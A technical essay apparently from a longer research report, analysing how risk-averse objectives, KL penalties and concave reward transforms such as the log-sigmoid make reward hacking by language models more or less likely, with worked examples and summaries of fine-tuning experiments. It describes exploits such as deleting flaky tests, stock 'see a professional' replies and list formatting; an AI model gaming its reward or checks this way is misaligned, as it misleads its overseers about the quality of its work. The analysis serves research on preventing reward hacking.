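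- Moving probability from the centre of the first gamble towards its tails, without changing the average, produces the second gamble, at least to any desired accuracy.

The second gamble is then riskier. Some pairs of gambles cannot be ranked this way, because risk-averse people would disagree about which to prefer.

The averages of an exploit and an honest strategy usually differ, which calls for a broader comparison known as second-order stochastic dominance. In *Stochastic dominance-constrained Markov decision processes* (2012), X dominates Y if E[u(X)] ≥ E[u(Y)] for every increasing concave u for which both averages exist. Checking every such function would be impossible, but it is enough to check shortfalls. X dominates Y exactly when

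E[(η − X)₊] ≤ E[(η − Y)₊] for every threshold η.

In words, X on average falls short of each threshold η by no more than Y does. Since min(X, η) = η − (η − X)₊, this is equivalent to X having at least as high an average as Y under every hard cap. Checking caps is enough to cover all increasing concave transforms, because sums of caps at different heights, plus a straight line if necessary, can approximate any of them.

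### When concavity can reverse a preference

Suppose that training on raw scores favours the exploit, so E[X] > E[Y]. Some increasing concave transform reverses this preference if and only if the exploit's scores are riskier in the sense that, for some threshold, they fall short of it by more on average than the honest strategy's scores do. A hard cap at that threshold then puts the honest strategy ahead. If there is no such threshold, the exploit dominates and every increasing concave u ranks it at least as high.

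The table applies this test to four exploits. The honest strategy has an even chance of 2 or 8.

| Strategy | Average, cap at 2 | Cap at 5 | Cap at 8 | No cap | Can a concave transform put honesty ahead? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest: 2 or 8 | 2.0 | 3.5 | 5.0 | 5.0 | – |
| Exploit: always 6 | 2.0 | 5.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | No |
| Exploit: honest score plus 3 | 2.0 | 5.0 | 6.5 | 8.0 | No |
| Exploit: 1 or 12, equally likely | 1.5 | 3.0 | 4.5 | 6.5 | Yes |
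| Exploit: 80 one time in ten, otherwise 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 8.0 | Yes |

The exploit that adds 3 points shows that the argument can hold without premise 2. Its scores are no steadier than honest ones, but they are higher in every situation, so no increasing per-sample transform, concave or not, can rank it below the honest strategy. The same is true of a preference for long or polite answers if that preference adds a constant bonus.

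A concave transform can favour an honest strategy over an exploit with lower variance if the exploit's failures are severe enough. Suppose an exploit scores 10 nine times out of ten and 0 otherwise, while an honest strategy scores 7 four times out of five and 17 otherwise. Both average 9. The exploit's variance is 9 and the honest strategy's is 16, but the average square root of the score is 2.85 for the exploit and 2.94 for the honest strategy. The exploit's variation comes mostly from rare failures, which a concave function penalises heavily, while the honest strategy's comes mostly from unusually good scores.

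The test shows only whether some curve could favour honesty, and a developer may have chosen one that does not. For an exploit that scores either 1 or 12, capping scores at 8 gives an average of 4.5, below the honest strategy's 5. With a cap at 9 the two strategies tie at 5, and with a cap at 10 the exploit is ahead with an average of 5.5.

### The imagined adversary in a risk measure

CVaR is not a per-sample transform, so the proof above does not cover it directly. It belongs to a family called coherent risk measures. Tamar, Chow and colleagues (2015), in *Policy Gradient for Coherent Risk Measures*, list four conditions that define the family, which they write for costs. For rewards, the conditions are:

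- Monotonicity: a gamble that pays at least as much as another in every outcome has at least as high a value.
- Translation invariance: adding a constant to every outcome adds the same constant to the value.
- Positive homogeneity: doubling every outcome doubles the value, and likewise for other multiples.
- Concavity: a blend of two gambles is worth at least the same blend of their values.

CVaR meets all four conditions, but the mean-variance objective fails the first, which is why it could rank a policy that scores 1 or 25 below one that always scores 1.

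A theorem that Tamar and colleagues use shows that every coherent risk measure equals the worst average over some set of reweightings. For rewards,

value(R) = min over w in W of E[w · R],

where each w assigns a non-negative weight to every outcome, the weights average 1, and W is the set of allowed reweightings. One can picture an adversary who makes bad outcomes more likely, within limits. For CVaR, no weight may exceed 1/α. With α = 0.75 and an even chance of 1 or 9, the adversary can raise the probability of the 1 from 1/2 to 2/3. The average becomes 3.67, which is the CVaR of this gamble.

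The adversary can change how often an outcome occurs but not its score. If an exploit always scores 6, its average is 6 under every reweighting, even if the true quality is always 2. An exploit that adds a constant bonus also keeps the whole bonus, because CVaR is translation invariant. For example, with α = 0.75, the honest strategy that scores 2 or 8 has a CVaR of 4, and the exploit that adds 3 points to each score has a CVaR of 7.

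Exponential utility is not coherent, because doubling the scores does not double its certainty equivalent, but it has a similar form:

−(1/a) · log E[e^(−a·R)] = min over Q of ( E_Q[R] + (1/a) · KL(Q, P) ).

P is the original distribution of outcomes and Q is the adversary's reweighting of it. The adversary may choose any Q, but a penalty for moving away from P is added to the average outcome. With a = 0.5 and an even chance of 1 or 9, the adversary raises the probability of the 1 to about 98%. The average falls to 1.14, and adding the penalty of 1.21 gives the certainty equivalent of 2.35. Here too, the adversary cannot lower the value of an exploit that always scores 6.

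### What risk-averse objectives are robust to

These results may seem to conflict with research that recommends risk-averse objectives for their robustness. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (Chow, Tamar and colleagues, 2015) proves one of the main results of this kind, for agents that move between states with known probabilities and incur costs along the way. The CVaR of the total cost equals the worst expected cost that an adversary can cause by changing the transition probabilities within a fixed budget. The adversary can multiply the probability of each step by some factor, as long as the product of these factors along any path does not exceed 1/α, but it cannot change the costs.

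Suppose a delivery robot gets 10 points for crossing a frozen river, but has a 5% chance of falling in and getting 0. Taking the road around the river earns 9 points for certain. Crossing averages 9.5 points, so a risk-neutral robot crosses. CVaR with α = 0.25 values crossing as if the chance of falling in were four times as high, which lowers its value to 8, so the robot takes the road. This is sensible if the 5% is only a rough estimate. But if a faulty sensor also reports 10 points when the robot falls in, crossing is worth 10 however the outcomes are reweighted, and the robot crosses.

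A risk-averse objective is therefore robust to errors in the probabilities. *Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses this robustness to train agents that cope with errors in a model of their environment. When a language model writes a single answer, the uncertainty is in which prompts arrive and which outputs the policy produces. A risk-averse objective can help if hard questions are more common among users than in the training set. Reward hacking, however, comes from errors in the scores, which the adversary cannot change.

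### The KL penalty as an adversary that changes scores

The KL penalty corresponds to a different adversary. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, show that maximising reward with such a penalty is equivalent to maximising reward against an adversary who can change the rewards within a budget. If β is the weight of the penalty, the worst change for a given policy π is to lower the score of each output y by

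Δ(y) = β · log(π(y) / π_ref(y)).

The adversary lowers the scores of outputs that the policy has made more likely than they were under the starting model π_ref, and raises the scores of outputs that it has made less likely. The budget for each prompt is

Σ π_ref(y) · e^(Δ(y)/β) ≤ 1,

where the sum is over all outputs.

Suppose the only two outputs are an exploit that scores 9 and an honest answer that scores 7. The starting model produces the exploit 1% of the time, the trained policy produces it 90% of the time, and β is 1. The adversary lowers the exploit's score by log 90, or about 4.5, and raises the honest answer's by about 2.3. The exploit now scores 4.5 and the honest answer 9.3. Reweighting the outcomes could not produce this reversal, because the reversal requires changing the scores.

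The budget prevents the adversary from lowering every score at once. Brekelmans and colleagues illustrate this with a small grid world in which an agent gets 5 points for reaching a pill and loses 1 for stepping in water. Next to the pill, the adversary lowers the reward for moving towards it and raises the reward for moving towards the water. The restriction does little harm when the concern is reward hacking, because an error that adds the same amount to the score of every output for a prompt does not change which output is best.

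A more serious limitation is that the size of each change depends on how common the output was under the starting model, not on whether its score is wrong. An honest answer as rare as the exploit would lose as many points if the policy made it equally common. The budget also prevents the adversary from lowering an output's score by more than β · log(1 / π_ref(y)). This limit is 4.6β for an exploit that the starting model produces 1% of the time, but only 0.69β for one that it produces half the time. The KL penalty therefore offers little protection against flaws that the starting model already shows often. Its protection against rare ones depends on the size of β relative to the gaps between scores, which a concave transform changes.

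## When risk aversion makes the exploit more attractive

If an exploit scores slightly less on average than honest answers, ordinary training favours the honest answers. A risk-averse objective can still favour the exploit if its scores vary less, and training then produces reward hacking that maximising the average score would have avoided.

### How much risk aversion it takes

The calculation is simplest for exponential utility and normally distributed scores. Let k be the risk coefficient, written as a in the earlier formulas. If a strategy's scores have mean μ and variance σ², the average of e^(−k·R) is e^(−k·μ + k²·σ²/2), so the certainty equivalent is

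−(1/k) · log E[e^(−k·R)] = μ − k · σ² / 2.

Suppose an honest strategy has a mean of 2.0 and a variance of 1, because it handles some problems well and others badly. An exploit has a mean of 1.8 and a variance of 0.01, and its true quality is far below 1.8.

| k | Honest strategy | Exploit | Higher value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (risk-neutral) | 2.000 | 1.800 | Honest |
| 0.2 | 1.900 | 1.799 | Honest |
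| 0.4 | 1.800 | 1.798 | Honest, barely |
| 1 | 1.500 | 1.795 | Exploit |
| 2 | 1.000 | 1.790 | Exploit |

The two strategies tie when k is twice the difference in means divided by the difference in variances, or 0.4/0.99 ≈ 0.40. Neither strategy dominates the other in the sense of the earlier proof, so their ranking depends on how risk-averse the objective is.

The honest strategy leads by only 0.2 points, which under the Bradley–Terry formula corresponds to a 55% chance that an annotator picks the higher-scoring answer. If the exploit's mean were 1.0, the lead would correspond to a 73% chance, and k would have to exceed 2.02 for the exploit to win. The threshold also depends on the scale of the scores. Doubling every score halves the original threshold to 0.20, so a value of k that is harmless with one reward model may be harmful with another.

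The formula is exact only for normally distributed scores. *Reinforcement Learning for Exponential Utility* (2026) notes that exponential utility depends on all moments of the distribution, so skew matters too. In each row below, the honest scores have a mean of 2 and a variance of 1, and the exploit is the same as before.

| Honest scores | Certainty equivalent at k = 1 | Value of k at which the exploit takes the lead |
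|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.50 | 0.40 |
| −1 one time in ten, otherwise 2.33 | 1.02 | 0.31 |
| 5 one time in ten, otherwise 1.67 | 1.77 | 0.74 |

Honest strategies with occasional bad failures are therefore the easiest to displace.

Changing the sign of the risk coefficient has the opposite effect. Sun and colleagues describe a risk-seeking exponential objective for training reasoning, and argue that the choice of utility reflects the designer's attitude to risk and that no single option is best. With a risk-seeking coefficient of 1, the honest strategy is worth 2.5 and the exploit 1.805. But a risk-seeking objective also makes strategies with rare, very large payoffs more attractive, such as the cleaning robot's software trick.

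### A variance penalty on pass-or-fail rewards

Concave per-sample transforms have no effect on pass-or-fail rewards, but the mean-variance objective does. For a strategy that passes with probability p, its value is

p − λ · p(1 − p).

Suppose an honest strategy passes 60% of the time and an exploit always passes. Without a variance penalty, their values are 0.6 and 1, a gap of 0.4. With λ = 1, the penalty lowers the honest strategy's value by 0.24 and leaves the exploit's unchanged, so the gap grows to 0.64.

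The exploit already scored higher than the honest strategy, but the wider gap makes it harder to deter. Suppose a developer can recognise the exploit and deducts 0.5 from its reward each time. Under a risk-neutral objective, the exploit is then worth 0.5, less than the honest strategy's 0.6. Under the variance penalty, the exploit is still worth 0.5, because a constant deduction adds no variance, but the honest strategy is worth only 0.36. The developer would need to deduct more than 0.64 to make the exploit worth less than the honest strategy.

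When λ = 1, the formula simplifies to p², which rises with p, so the policy that passes more often still ranks higher. A heavier penalty can reverse that ranking. With λ = 2, a policy that passes 25% of the time is worth −0.125, which is less than the 0 for a policy that always fails.

The ranking can also change at λ = 1 if the developer measures variance within each prompt and then averages. Suppose the honest strategy passes 70% of the time on every prompt, while the exploit always passes on 60% of prompts and never on the rest. The honest strategy is worth 0.49 and the exploit 0.6, although the exploit passes less often overall. If the developer measures variance across all attempts together, the honest strategy is still worth 0.49, but the exploit is worth only 0.36.

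### Choosing separately for each prompt

These examples assume that the policy must adopt or reject each strategy as a whole. If it can choose separately for each prompt, and the scorer always gives the same output the same score, the policy has no variance to avoid.

Suppose that half of the prompts are easy. Honest answers score 3 on easy prompts and 1 on hard ones, while the exploit scores 1.8 on both. If the policy must use the same strategy on every prompt, honest answers average 2 and the exploit averages 1.8, but with k = 1 their certainty equivalents are 1.57 and 1.8, so risk aversion favours the exploit. A policy that can tell the prompts apart does better by answering easy prompts honestly and using the exploit on hard ones, which averages 2.4. It would make the same choices under any increasing transform of the reward, because 3 is more than 1.8 and 1.8 is more than 1, so it hacks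 on the hard prompts with or without risk aversion.

This objection also holds for CVaR, because CVaR is monotonic, but not for a mean-variance objective computed across prompts. The mixed policy has a variance of 0.36, so with λ = 2 it is worth 1.68, while using the exploit everywhere is worth 1.8. The objective then favours the exploit even on easy prompts, where honest answers score higher.

The objection seems to apply well to text generation with a fixed reward model. Chaudhary and colleagues use a formal description in which the policy's action is to choose the next token, and the next state is the text so far plus that token. Apart from the choice of prompt, all the randomness comes from the policy, which could in principle always give its highest-scoring output.

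### When strategies compete as wholes

A policy may be unable to produce the highest-scoring output reliably. Suppose that on a single mathematics problem, a correct answer scores 3, a wrong one scores 1 and the exploit scores 1.8. The policy's honest reasoning reaches the correct answer half of the time, and the policy cannot tell which attempts have succeeded. It must therefore choose between an even chance of 3 or 1 and a certain 1.8. The honest strategy has a variance of 1 even though the scorer is deterministic and there is only one prompt, and exponential utility with k = 1 favours the exploit.

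This variance would disappear if the policy learned to solve the problem reliably. But once the exploit has displaced most honest attempts, training has few left to reinforce. Risk aversion early in training could therefore have a lasting effect, even if the honest strategy would eventually have become less variable.

Shared parameters link different prompts in a similar way. An update that makes a model apologise on one prompt can make it apologise on others. If the policy cannot distinguish hard prompts from easy ones, or if using the exploit on some prompts makes it more likely on others, the packages in the earlier example do compete, and the exploit wins once k exceeds about 0.41. The strength of this link is a matter of degree, because training can gradually teach a policy to use an exploit only where it increases reward.

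Random environments and random graders create variance that no policy can remove by choosing better outputs. *Risk-Sensitive Exponential Actor Critic* (2026) identifies chance in the environment's response and chance in the reward signal as the two sources of variability that risk-sensitive reinforcement learning penalises. For example, a coding agent might repair a program whose tests sometimes fail because a server is slow. Deleting the tests would give a steadier result. An agent that acted honestly would face a gamble even if it chose separately for each task, so the objection does not apply.

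When the grader causes the randomness, a developer can average several verdicts on the same output before applying the transform. If all the variance in the first example came from independent grader errors, averaging four verdicts would cut both variances to a quarter and raise the threshold for k from about 0.40 to 1.62. Averaging would not reduce variance from the environment or the policy's mistakes.

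### Gains on the worst prompts

In experiments, risk-averse fine-tuning raised the scores of the worst outputs. Chaudhary and colleagues trained the language model GPT-2 (117 million parameters) to continue movie reviews positively and online comments without toxicity. They also trained GPT-J (6 billion parameters) on the movie reviews. Sentiment and toxicity classifiers supplied the rewards.

Each training step for GPT-2 began with 128 completions. For the first 30 steps, the researchers trained on all of them. They then discarded a growing share of the highest-scoring ones, until only the worst 40% remained for movie reviews and the worst 20% for the Jigsaw dataset of Wikipedia comments. The table gives average scores on the most negative or toxic test prompts, where higher is better.

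| Task and model | Ordinary RLHF | Risk-averse RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Movie reviews, GPT-2 | −1.16 | −0.44 |
| Jigsaw comments, GPT-2 | 1.69 | 2.06 |
| RealToxicityPrompts web text, GPT-2 | 2.56 | 2.83 |
| Movie reviews, GPT-J | −1.51 | −1.11 |

The GPT-2 results are averages over three training runs, while the GPT-J results come from one run. If the classifiers are accurate on these texts, the gains are what a developer would want.

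The risk-averse models also had higher average scores over all prompts, with 1.24 against 1.01 for GPT-J on movie reviews and 4.58 against 4.29 for GPT-2 on RealToxicityPrompts. So these experiments do not show the tradeoff in the normal-score example, where risk aversion lowers the average score but makes scores less variable. A more likely explanation is that concentrating on low-scoring completions made training more effective or moved the policy further from its starting point.

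Chaudhary and colleagues used the same classifiers for training and evaluation, so higher scores could mean either that the text was better or that it exploited the classifier more effectively. They also measured length and diversity, and report that the model did not resort to repeating words such as "great". In addition, they measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better. For GPT-2 on movie reviews, it rose slightly, from 44.3 to 47.4. But they calculated it on a fixed set of positive reviews, so it measures how well the model predicts those reviews and provides little evidence about the quality of the model's own completions.

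Their sample outputs suggest why an independent check matters. One prompt calls a movie awful and its plot stupid, then breaks off at "The acting". The risk-averse model continues that the acting "was fantastic" and that the writer would watch the movie over and over again. The classifier scored this continuation 0.69 and the ordinary model's −1.50. The task was to complete reviews coherently as well as positively, and abrupt praise is positive but not coherent. Such praise could be an exploit that works on almost any negative review, but a few selected samples cannot show how common it was.

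Stronger risk aversion raised both reward and perplexity. When the researchers kept 20% of completions instead of 40%, the average reward on movie reviews rose from 1.57 to 1.76 and perplexity rose from 46.3 to 48.6. More hacking could produce this pattern, but so could more intensive training on the intended task.

### Risk aversion within each prompt

Liu and colleagues' method produces a single policy that lets users choose the level of risk aversion. It is closer to the argument's setting because it applies CVaR within each prompt, so hard prompts do not automatically fill the worst fraction. They trained 70-million- and 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia models on movie reviews, toxic web text and a dataset of harmful requests, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the harmful requests only. To evaluate a policy, they drew 64 responses to each prompt and averaged the worst fraction.

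They also used Chaudhary and colleagues' method to train separate policies at fixed risk levels. On movie reviews, the score was the classifier's probability that the text was positive. The table compares the most and least risk-averse of these policies for the smallest model.

| Training target | Worst 20% of responses | Worst 80% of responses |
|---|---|---|
| Worst 10% of outcomes | 0.66 | 0.79 |
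| Worst 90% of outcomes | 0.29 | 0.89 |

The more risk-averse policy did much better on its worst responses and somewhat worse on the broader measure. This resembles the trade-off in the normal-score example, but the difference of 0.10 on the broader measure may be due to chance, since the standard deviations across five training runs were about 0.25. On the other two tasks, the more risk-averse policy did better on both measures. The single adjustable policy performed similarly to the separate ones, scoring 0.67 on the worst 20% of movie-review responses and 0.90 on the worst 80%.

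Liu and colleagues used a judge other than the training reward, a Gemma model with 31 billion parameters that scored the safety of responses from 0 to 10. Against the adjustable policy based on the smallest Pythia model, the untrained model won none of the comparisons on harmful requests and between 9.9% and 23.8% of those on movie reviews. This is evidence that fine-tuning improved something besides the score it optimised.

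However, the judge's comparisons did not include a policy trained with ordinary, risk-neutral RLHF, so they cannot show what risk aversion itself contributed. An answer can also score well on safety only because it is evasive or incoherent. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that optimising a learned proxy may lead to reward hacking or superficial improvements, and they did not run a human evaluation.

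### An effect derived but not yet observed

Neither study identifies an exploit in advance and measures whether risk aversion makes it more common. *RVPO* does not test this either, because it penalises variation between several rewards for the same output.

The calculations show that the predicted shift towards steady exploits follows under the stated conditions, but no experiment seems to have isolated it, and researchers have not yet observed it in a language model.

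Researchers could test this directly by planting an exploit that always scores 1.8 in a task where honest attempts average 2.0 with a variance of 1. They would train policies with k below and above 0.40, hold the distance from the starting model fixed, and count how often each policy used the exploit. They would then repeat the experiment with random noise added to the exploit's score so that its variance was also 1. If the exploit is attractive because its score is steady, raising k should make it more common in the first experiment but not in the second.

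## What concave transforms do when a KL penalty is present

Some experiments seem to contradict the argument. Wang and colleagues trained language models on a concave function of a reward model's score, and the models relied less on systematic shortcuts such as formatting answers as lists. A policy can write a list in reply to almost any prompt, so this looks like the kind of reliable exploit that risk aversion would not discourage.

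The earlier proofs about concave transforms concerned which of two strategies has the higher value. Under a KL penalty, the size of the difference also matters, and a transform can make the exploit's value so little higher that the optimal policy stays close to the reference policy.

### The policy that training aims for

For a single prompt, training on a transformed score maximises

E_y[u(y)] − β · KL(π, π_ref),

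where u(y) is short for the transformed score of output y. The best policy is the starting model reweighted by an exponential function of that score:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · e^(u(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. This follows from rewriting the objective as

β · log Z − β · KL(π, π*).

The first term does not depend on the policy. The second is never positive, and it reaches zero only when π equals π*.

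Z cancels when we compare two outputs, which leaves

π*(exploit) / π*(honest) = π_ref(exploit) / π_ref(honest) · e^((u(exploit) − u(honest))/β).

The last factor is the exploit's uplift, or how much training multiplies the odds of the exploit relative to the honest answer. The uplift grows exponentially with the gap between their transformed scores, so shrinking the gap can greatly reduce it even if the scores stay in the same order.

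### Deriving the centred log-sigmoid

Wang and colleagues chose their transform by first deciding what the trained model should do. They call an answer good if people would prefer it to a reference answer for the same prompt. The trained model should then produce what the starting model would produce, given that the answer is good. By Bayes' rule, the probability of each output y under that model is proportional to

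π_ref(y) · P(good, given y).

To let developers adjust how strongly training favours good answers, they raise the second factor to the power 1/β. The best policy multiplies π_ref(y) by e^(u(y)/β), so the two match when

u(y) = log P(good, given y) = log σ(r(y) − r_ref).

The last step uses the Bradley–Terry formula for the probability that people prefer y to the reference answer. From here on, scores are centred so that the reference answer scores 0.

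In this derivation, the uplift from raw scores is the ratio of the two answers' odds of being good, raised to the power 1/β. The log-sigmoid replaces these odds with the probabilities of being good. Wang and colleagues give an example with β = 1, where one answer has a 99% chance of beating the reference and another has a 99.9% chance. Training on raw scores multiplies the second answer's odds relative to the first by about 10, while training on the transformed scores multiplies them by about 1.01. They doubt that a learned reward model can reliably tell two such answers apart.

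The derivation assumes that the reward model's probabilities are correct, but they are wrong for an exploit. A reward model may imply a 99.75% chance that people would prefer an answer they would usually reject. The transform limits how strongly training acts on this mistake but does not correct it.

### A capped uplift

Suppose an exploit has a centred score of 6, an honest answer has a centred score of 2, and β is 0.5. On raw scores the gap is 4 and the uplift is e⁸, or about 2,981. The log-sigmoid turns the two scores into −0.0025 and −0.1269. The gap falls to about 0.124 and the uplift to about 1.28.

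The table shows the exploit's share of outputs if these are the only two answers and training reaches the best policy.

| Starting odds of exploit to honest answer | Share at the start | After training on raw scores | After training on the log-sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10,000 | 0.01% | 23% | 0.013% |
| 1 to 100 | 1.0% | 96.8% | 1.3% |
| 1 to 2 | 33.3% | 99.9% | 39.1% |

With the log-sigmoid, an exploit that is rare at the start stays rare, while one that is already common becomes somewhat more common.

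Raising the exploit's score further would barely increase its uplift. Probabilities cannot exceed 1, so the uplift is at most P(honest answer is good)^(−1/β), which is 1.29 here even if the exploit scores a million. This limit matters most for heavy-tailed errors, which a KL penalty alone may not contain.

But the uplift never falls below 1 as long as the exploit scores higher than the honest answer, so training never discourages the exploit relative to that answer. Small uplifts can also accumulate. If a developer uses each trained policy as the starting model for the next round, ten rounds with an uplift of 1.28 multiply the odds by about 12.

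Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, show how far a rare pattern can spread when training uses raw scores. They trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model to write a counsellor's replies, using a reward model fitted to psychologists' preferences and a KL regulariser. Within 200 steps, the share of replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%. If one reply in a thousand had begun that way at the start, the odds of that opening would have risen about 1,500-fold, which requires a lead of only 7.3β under the formula.

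Starting a reply with "Okay" is harmless in itself, but other measures suggest that the policy was hacking. Its score on MindEval, a benchmark of mental-health support conversations, fell from a peak of 3.69 to 3.37, while the reward model's score kept rising.

Baldo and colleagues used penalties rather than a concave transform. A language model periodically looked for patterns that the reward model seemed to favour, and training subtracted 0.5 points each time a judge found one in a reply. Replies that began with "Okay" became more common until a specific penalty for that opening took effect. With these penalties, the final MindEval score was 3.80.

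Unlike a concave transform, a deduction can push the uplift below 1. In the running example, a developer who can recognise the exploit must deduct more than 4 points from the exploit's raw score to cancel its lead, but only about 0.125 from its transformed score. Deducting 0.5 after the transform would lower the uplift from 1.28 to 0.47. A concave transform can therefore make an exploit easier to deter, whereas the variance penalty on pass-or-fail rewards made it harder.

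### Where honest answers score badly

The cap on the uplift depends on how well honest answers score. If the honest answer scores −2 instead of 2, it has only a 12% chance of beating the reference, and the exploit's uplift over it is about 70 after the transform. Without the transform, the uplift would be about 8.9 million, so the transform still helps. But the remaining incentive to hack is concentrated on prompts where honest answers score badly.

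Suppose the starting model produces the exploit 0.1% of the time on every prompt. On easy prompts, it also produces a good honest answer (score 2) 9.9% of the time and a poor one (score −2) 90% of the time. On hard prompts, it produces the poor answer 99.9% of the time and never the good one. The table shows the exploit's share under the best policy.

| Training objective | Easy prompts | Hard prompts |
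|---|---|---|
| Raw score, β = 0.5 | 96.8% | 99.99% |
| Log-sigmoid, β = 0.5 | 1.1% | 6.6% |
| Log-sigmoid, β = 0.05 | 10.8% | nearly 100% |

On easy prompts, the transform still multiplies the good answer's odds relative to the poor one by about 55, so most of the probability moves to the good answer. On hard prompts, only the exploit scores better than the poor answer. The transform gives the same reward to a real improvement and an exploit that scores equally well. If the policy's shared parameters carry the exploit over from hard prompts to easy ones, the overall effect could be larger than the table shows.

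The protection depends heavily on β. In the last row, cutting β from 0.5 to 0.05 raises the exploit's uplift over the good honest answer from 1.28 to about 12, and on hard prompts the policy almost always produces the exploit. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) derives a similar relationship without a concave transform, in which the harm from an inaccurate reward grows as the error grows and as the KL penalty shrinks.

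Whether a prompt counts as hard in this sense also depends on the reference answer. For helpfulness, Wang and colleagues set the reference score at the 85th percentile of the starting model's own scores on the prompt. If all the starting model's answers to a prompt are about equally bad, the reference is bad too, and their centred scores are near 0. The exploit's uplift over them is then at most 4 with β = 0.5. The larger uplift of 70 applies where most of the starting model's answers are much worse than its occasional better ones.

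### Fewer shortcuts at the same distance from the starting model

Wang and colleagues tested the log-sigmoid with a single reward on two of Anthropic's datasets. In one, with about 44,000 examples, people had chosen the more helpful of two replies. In the other, with about 42,000, they had chosen the more harmless. Wang and colleagues used half of each training set to fit a 220-million-parameter reward model and the other half to train the policy, a small PaLM 2 model. They trained the policy with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning method that limits the size of each update, and repeated the training with several values of β.

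The reference for harmlessness was a stock refusal such as "I can't answer that". For helpfulness, it was the 85th percentile for each prompt, predicted by models fitted to 64 sampled answers per prompt.

At every KL distance, policies trained on the transformed score improved more over the starting model than policies trained on the raw score. This held for two evaluators not used in training, a larger reward model fitted to the same preference data and a larger PaLM 2 model prompted to choose between answers.

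The researchers also counted how often policies used two shortcuts. For helpfulness, they counted answers formatted as lists, which earlier work had linked to reward hacking. For harmlessness, they found that a policy trained on raw scores had begun to give similar answers to different questions, often telling the user to talk to a professional, so they counted answers containing words such as "therapist", "doctor" or "lawyer". At matched KL, policies trained on the transformed score used both shortcuts substantially less.

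These counts are imperfect because a keyword search cannot distinguish a needless referral from sensible advice to see a doctor. The larger reward model may also share some of the smaller one's errors, since both were trained on the same data. But the second judge, which did not depend on that data, also preferred the policies with fewer shortcuts, so the drop probably reflects less hacking.

Runs with transformed scores used smaller KL coefficients (β) than runs with raw scores, in order to match KL distances. For helpfulness, β ranged from about 0.09 to 0.29 with raw scores and from about 0.02 to 0.14 with transformed scores. For harmlessness, the ranges were about 0.20 to 0.47 and 0.03 to 0.29, respectively.

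Smaller KL coefficients reduce the protection. With β = 0.02, the exploit's uplift in the running example would be about 500 instead of 1.28. However, training on raw scores with β = 0.09 would give an uplift above 10¹⁹. Real training stops long before such numbers, but the comparison shows that smaller coefficients need not cancel the transform's effect.

Matching the KL distance also helps to rule out the simpler explanation that smaller rewards make the policy move less. Multiplying every score by a constant is equivalent to changing β, so it only selects a different point on the same trade-off between score and KL distance. A gain at equal KL distance must come from something else, most plausibly the transform's curvature moving the policy towards different outputs. The scores support this, since policies trained on transformed scores produced fewer very high scores and fewer very low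 ones at about the same KL distance.

The log-sigmoid curve works only after centring, which means subtracting the reference score. On the helpfulness task, applying the curve without centring gave worse results than using raw scores. Centring alone made no difference, as theory predicts.

In the running example, suppose the arbitrary zero point makes every score on a prompt 8 points higher. The poor answer, the good answer and the exploit then score 6, 10 and 14, where the log-sigmoid is almost flat. The good answer's uplift over the poor one falls from 55 to 1.005, so training barely raises the good answer's probability relative to the poor one's. If every score is 8 points lower instead, the exploit's uplift over the good answer rises to about 2,300, close to the raw figure.

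The curve had only a small effect in one set of experiments. When Maura-Rivero and colleagues summed a helpfulness reward and a harmlessness reward, removing the diminishing gains above a threshold made answers slightly less harmless and slightly more helpful.

### Eight ways to treat the reward

In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues compared a wider range of methods and got less encouraging results for the log-sigmoid. In their main experiments, they trained Gemma2-2B, a language model with about 2 billion parameters, on UltraFeedback-Binarized, a dataset of about 33,000 examples. They used PPO with a KL coefficient of 0.005. Three of their eight treatments change the reward model itself, and five transform its scores.

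The table gives each policy's win rate against the starting model after one pass through the data, as judged by DeepSeek-V3 and adjusted for answer length. A win rate of 50% would mean the two were evenly matched.

| Treatment of the reward | Win rate |
|---|---|
| None | 0.1% |
| Average the weights of five reward models | 60.7% |
| Separate length from quality in the reward model | 0.0% |
| Discourage large scores when training the reward model | 0.0% |
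| Subtract the running mean and divide by the running standard deviation | 0.0% |
| Clip to within one standard deviation of the running mean | 0.0% |
| Rescale using the running minimum and maximum | 67.0% |
| Centred log-sigmoid | 47.6% |
| Centred sigmoid | 70.8% |

Training on the untreated score collapsed. When asked for help with a presentation on chip design in aerospace, one policy replied with grand but meaningless phrases about "cosmic threads" and "celestial gardens". The log-sigmoid prevented most of this damage, but the policy trained with it still ended slightly behind the starting model. That policy's reward-model score kept rising while its win rate fell, and Fu and colleagues list the log-sigmoid among the methods that failed to stop reward hacking.

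The differences were much smaller at each run's best checkpoint, where untreated training reached 70.5% and training with the log-sigmoid reached 72.2%. Successful treatments therefore mostly prevented later declines in quality. A developer with a trustworthy measure of quality could have stopped untreated training early and obtained a similar model.

Fu and colleagues' preferred method averages σ(r − r_ref) over ten reference answers, although one reference answer worked about as well. The sigmoid is concave only above the reference score, because its slope rises up to that point and falls beyond it. Far above the reference score, its slope is almost the same as the log-sigmoid's.

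The formula for the best policy does not explain why the two curves performed so differently. With β = 0.005, the exploit's uplift in the running example is about 65 billion under the log-sigmoid and 14 billion under the sigmoid. Both are large enough that, if training ran to completion, the exploit would dominate under either curve unless it was extraordinarily rare at the start. The sigmoid's advantage must therefore come largely from the path training takes before completion.

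The sigmoid may also only postpone reward hacking. When Fu and colleagues used it to train Llama3-8B on Anthropic's helpfulness data, the win rate stayed above 60% between 10,000 and 30,000 steps, but the model showed signs of hacking towards the end.

### Reward ceilings

Fu and colleagues also tested hard caps, including one that limited the raw score to 5, and found that lowering the maximum reward reduced hacking. In several runs without effective protection, the win rate began to fall when the reward model's score reached about 6, so a cap below that level gives the policy no extra reward for reaching the scores where hacking began.

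A ceiling at or below the honest answer's score gives the honest answer and the exploit the same reward. The uplift is then 1, and the KL penalty keeps the odds where they started. A ceiling slightly above that score leaves some incentive to exploit. In the running example, a ceiling of 3 leaves a reward gap of 1 and an uplift of 7.4.

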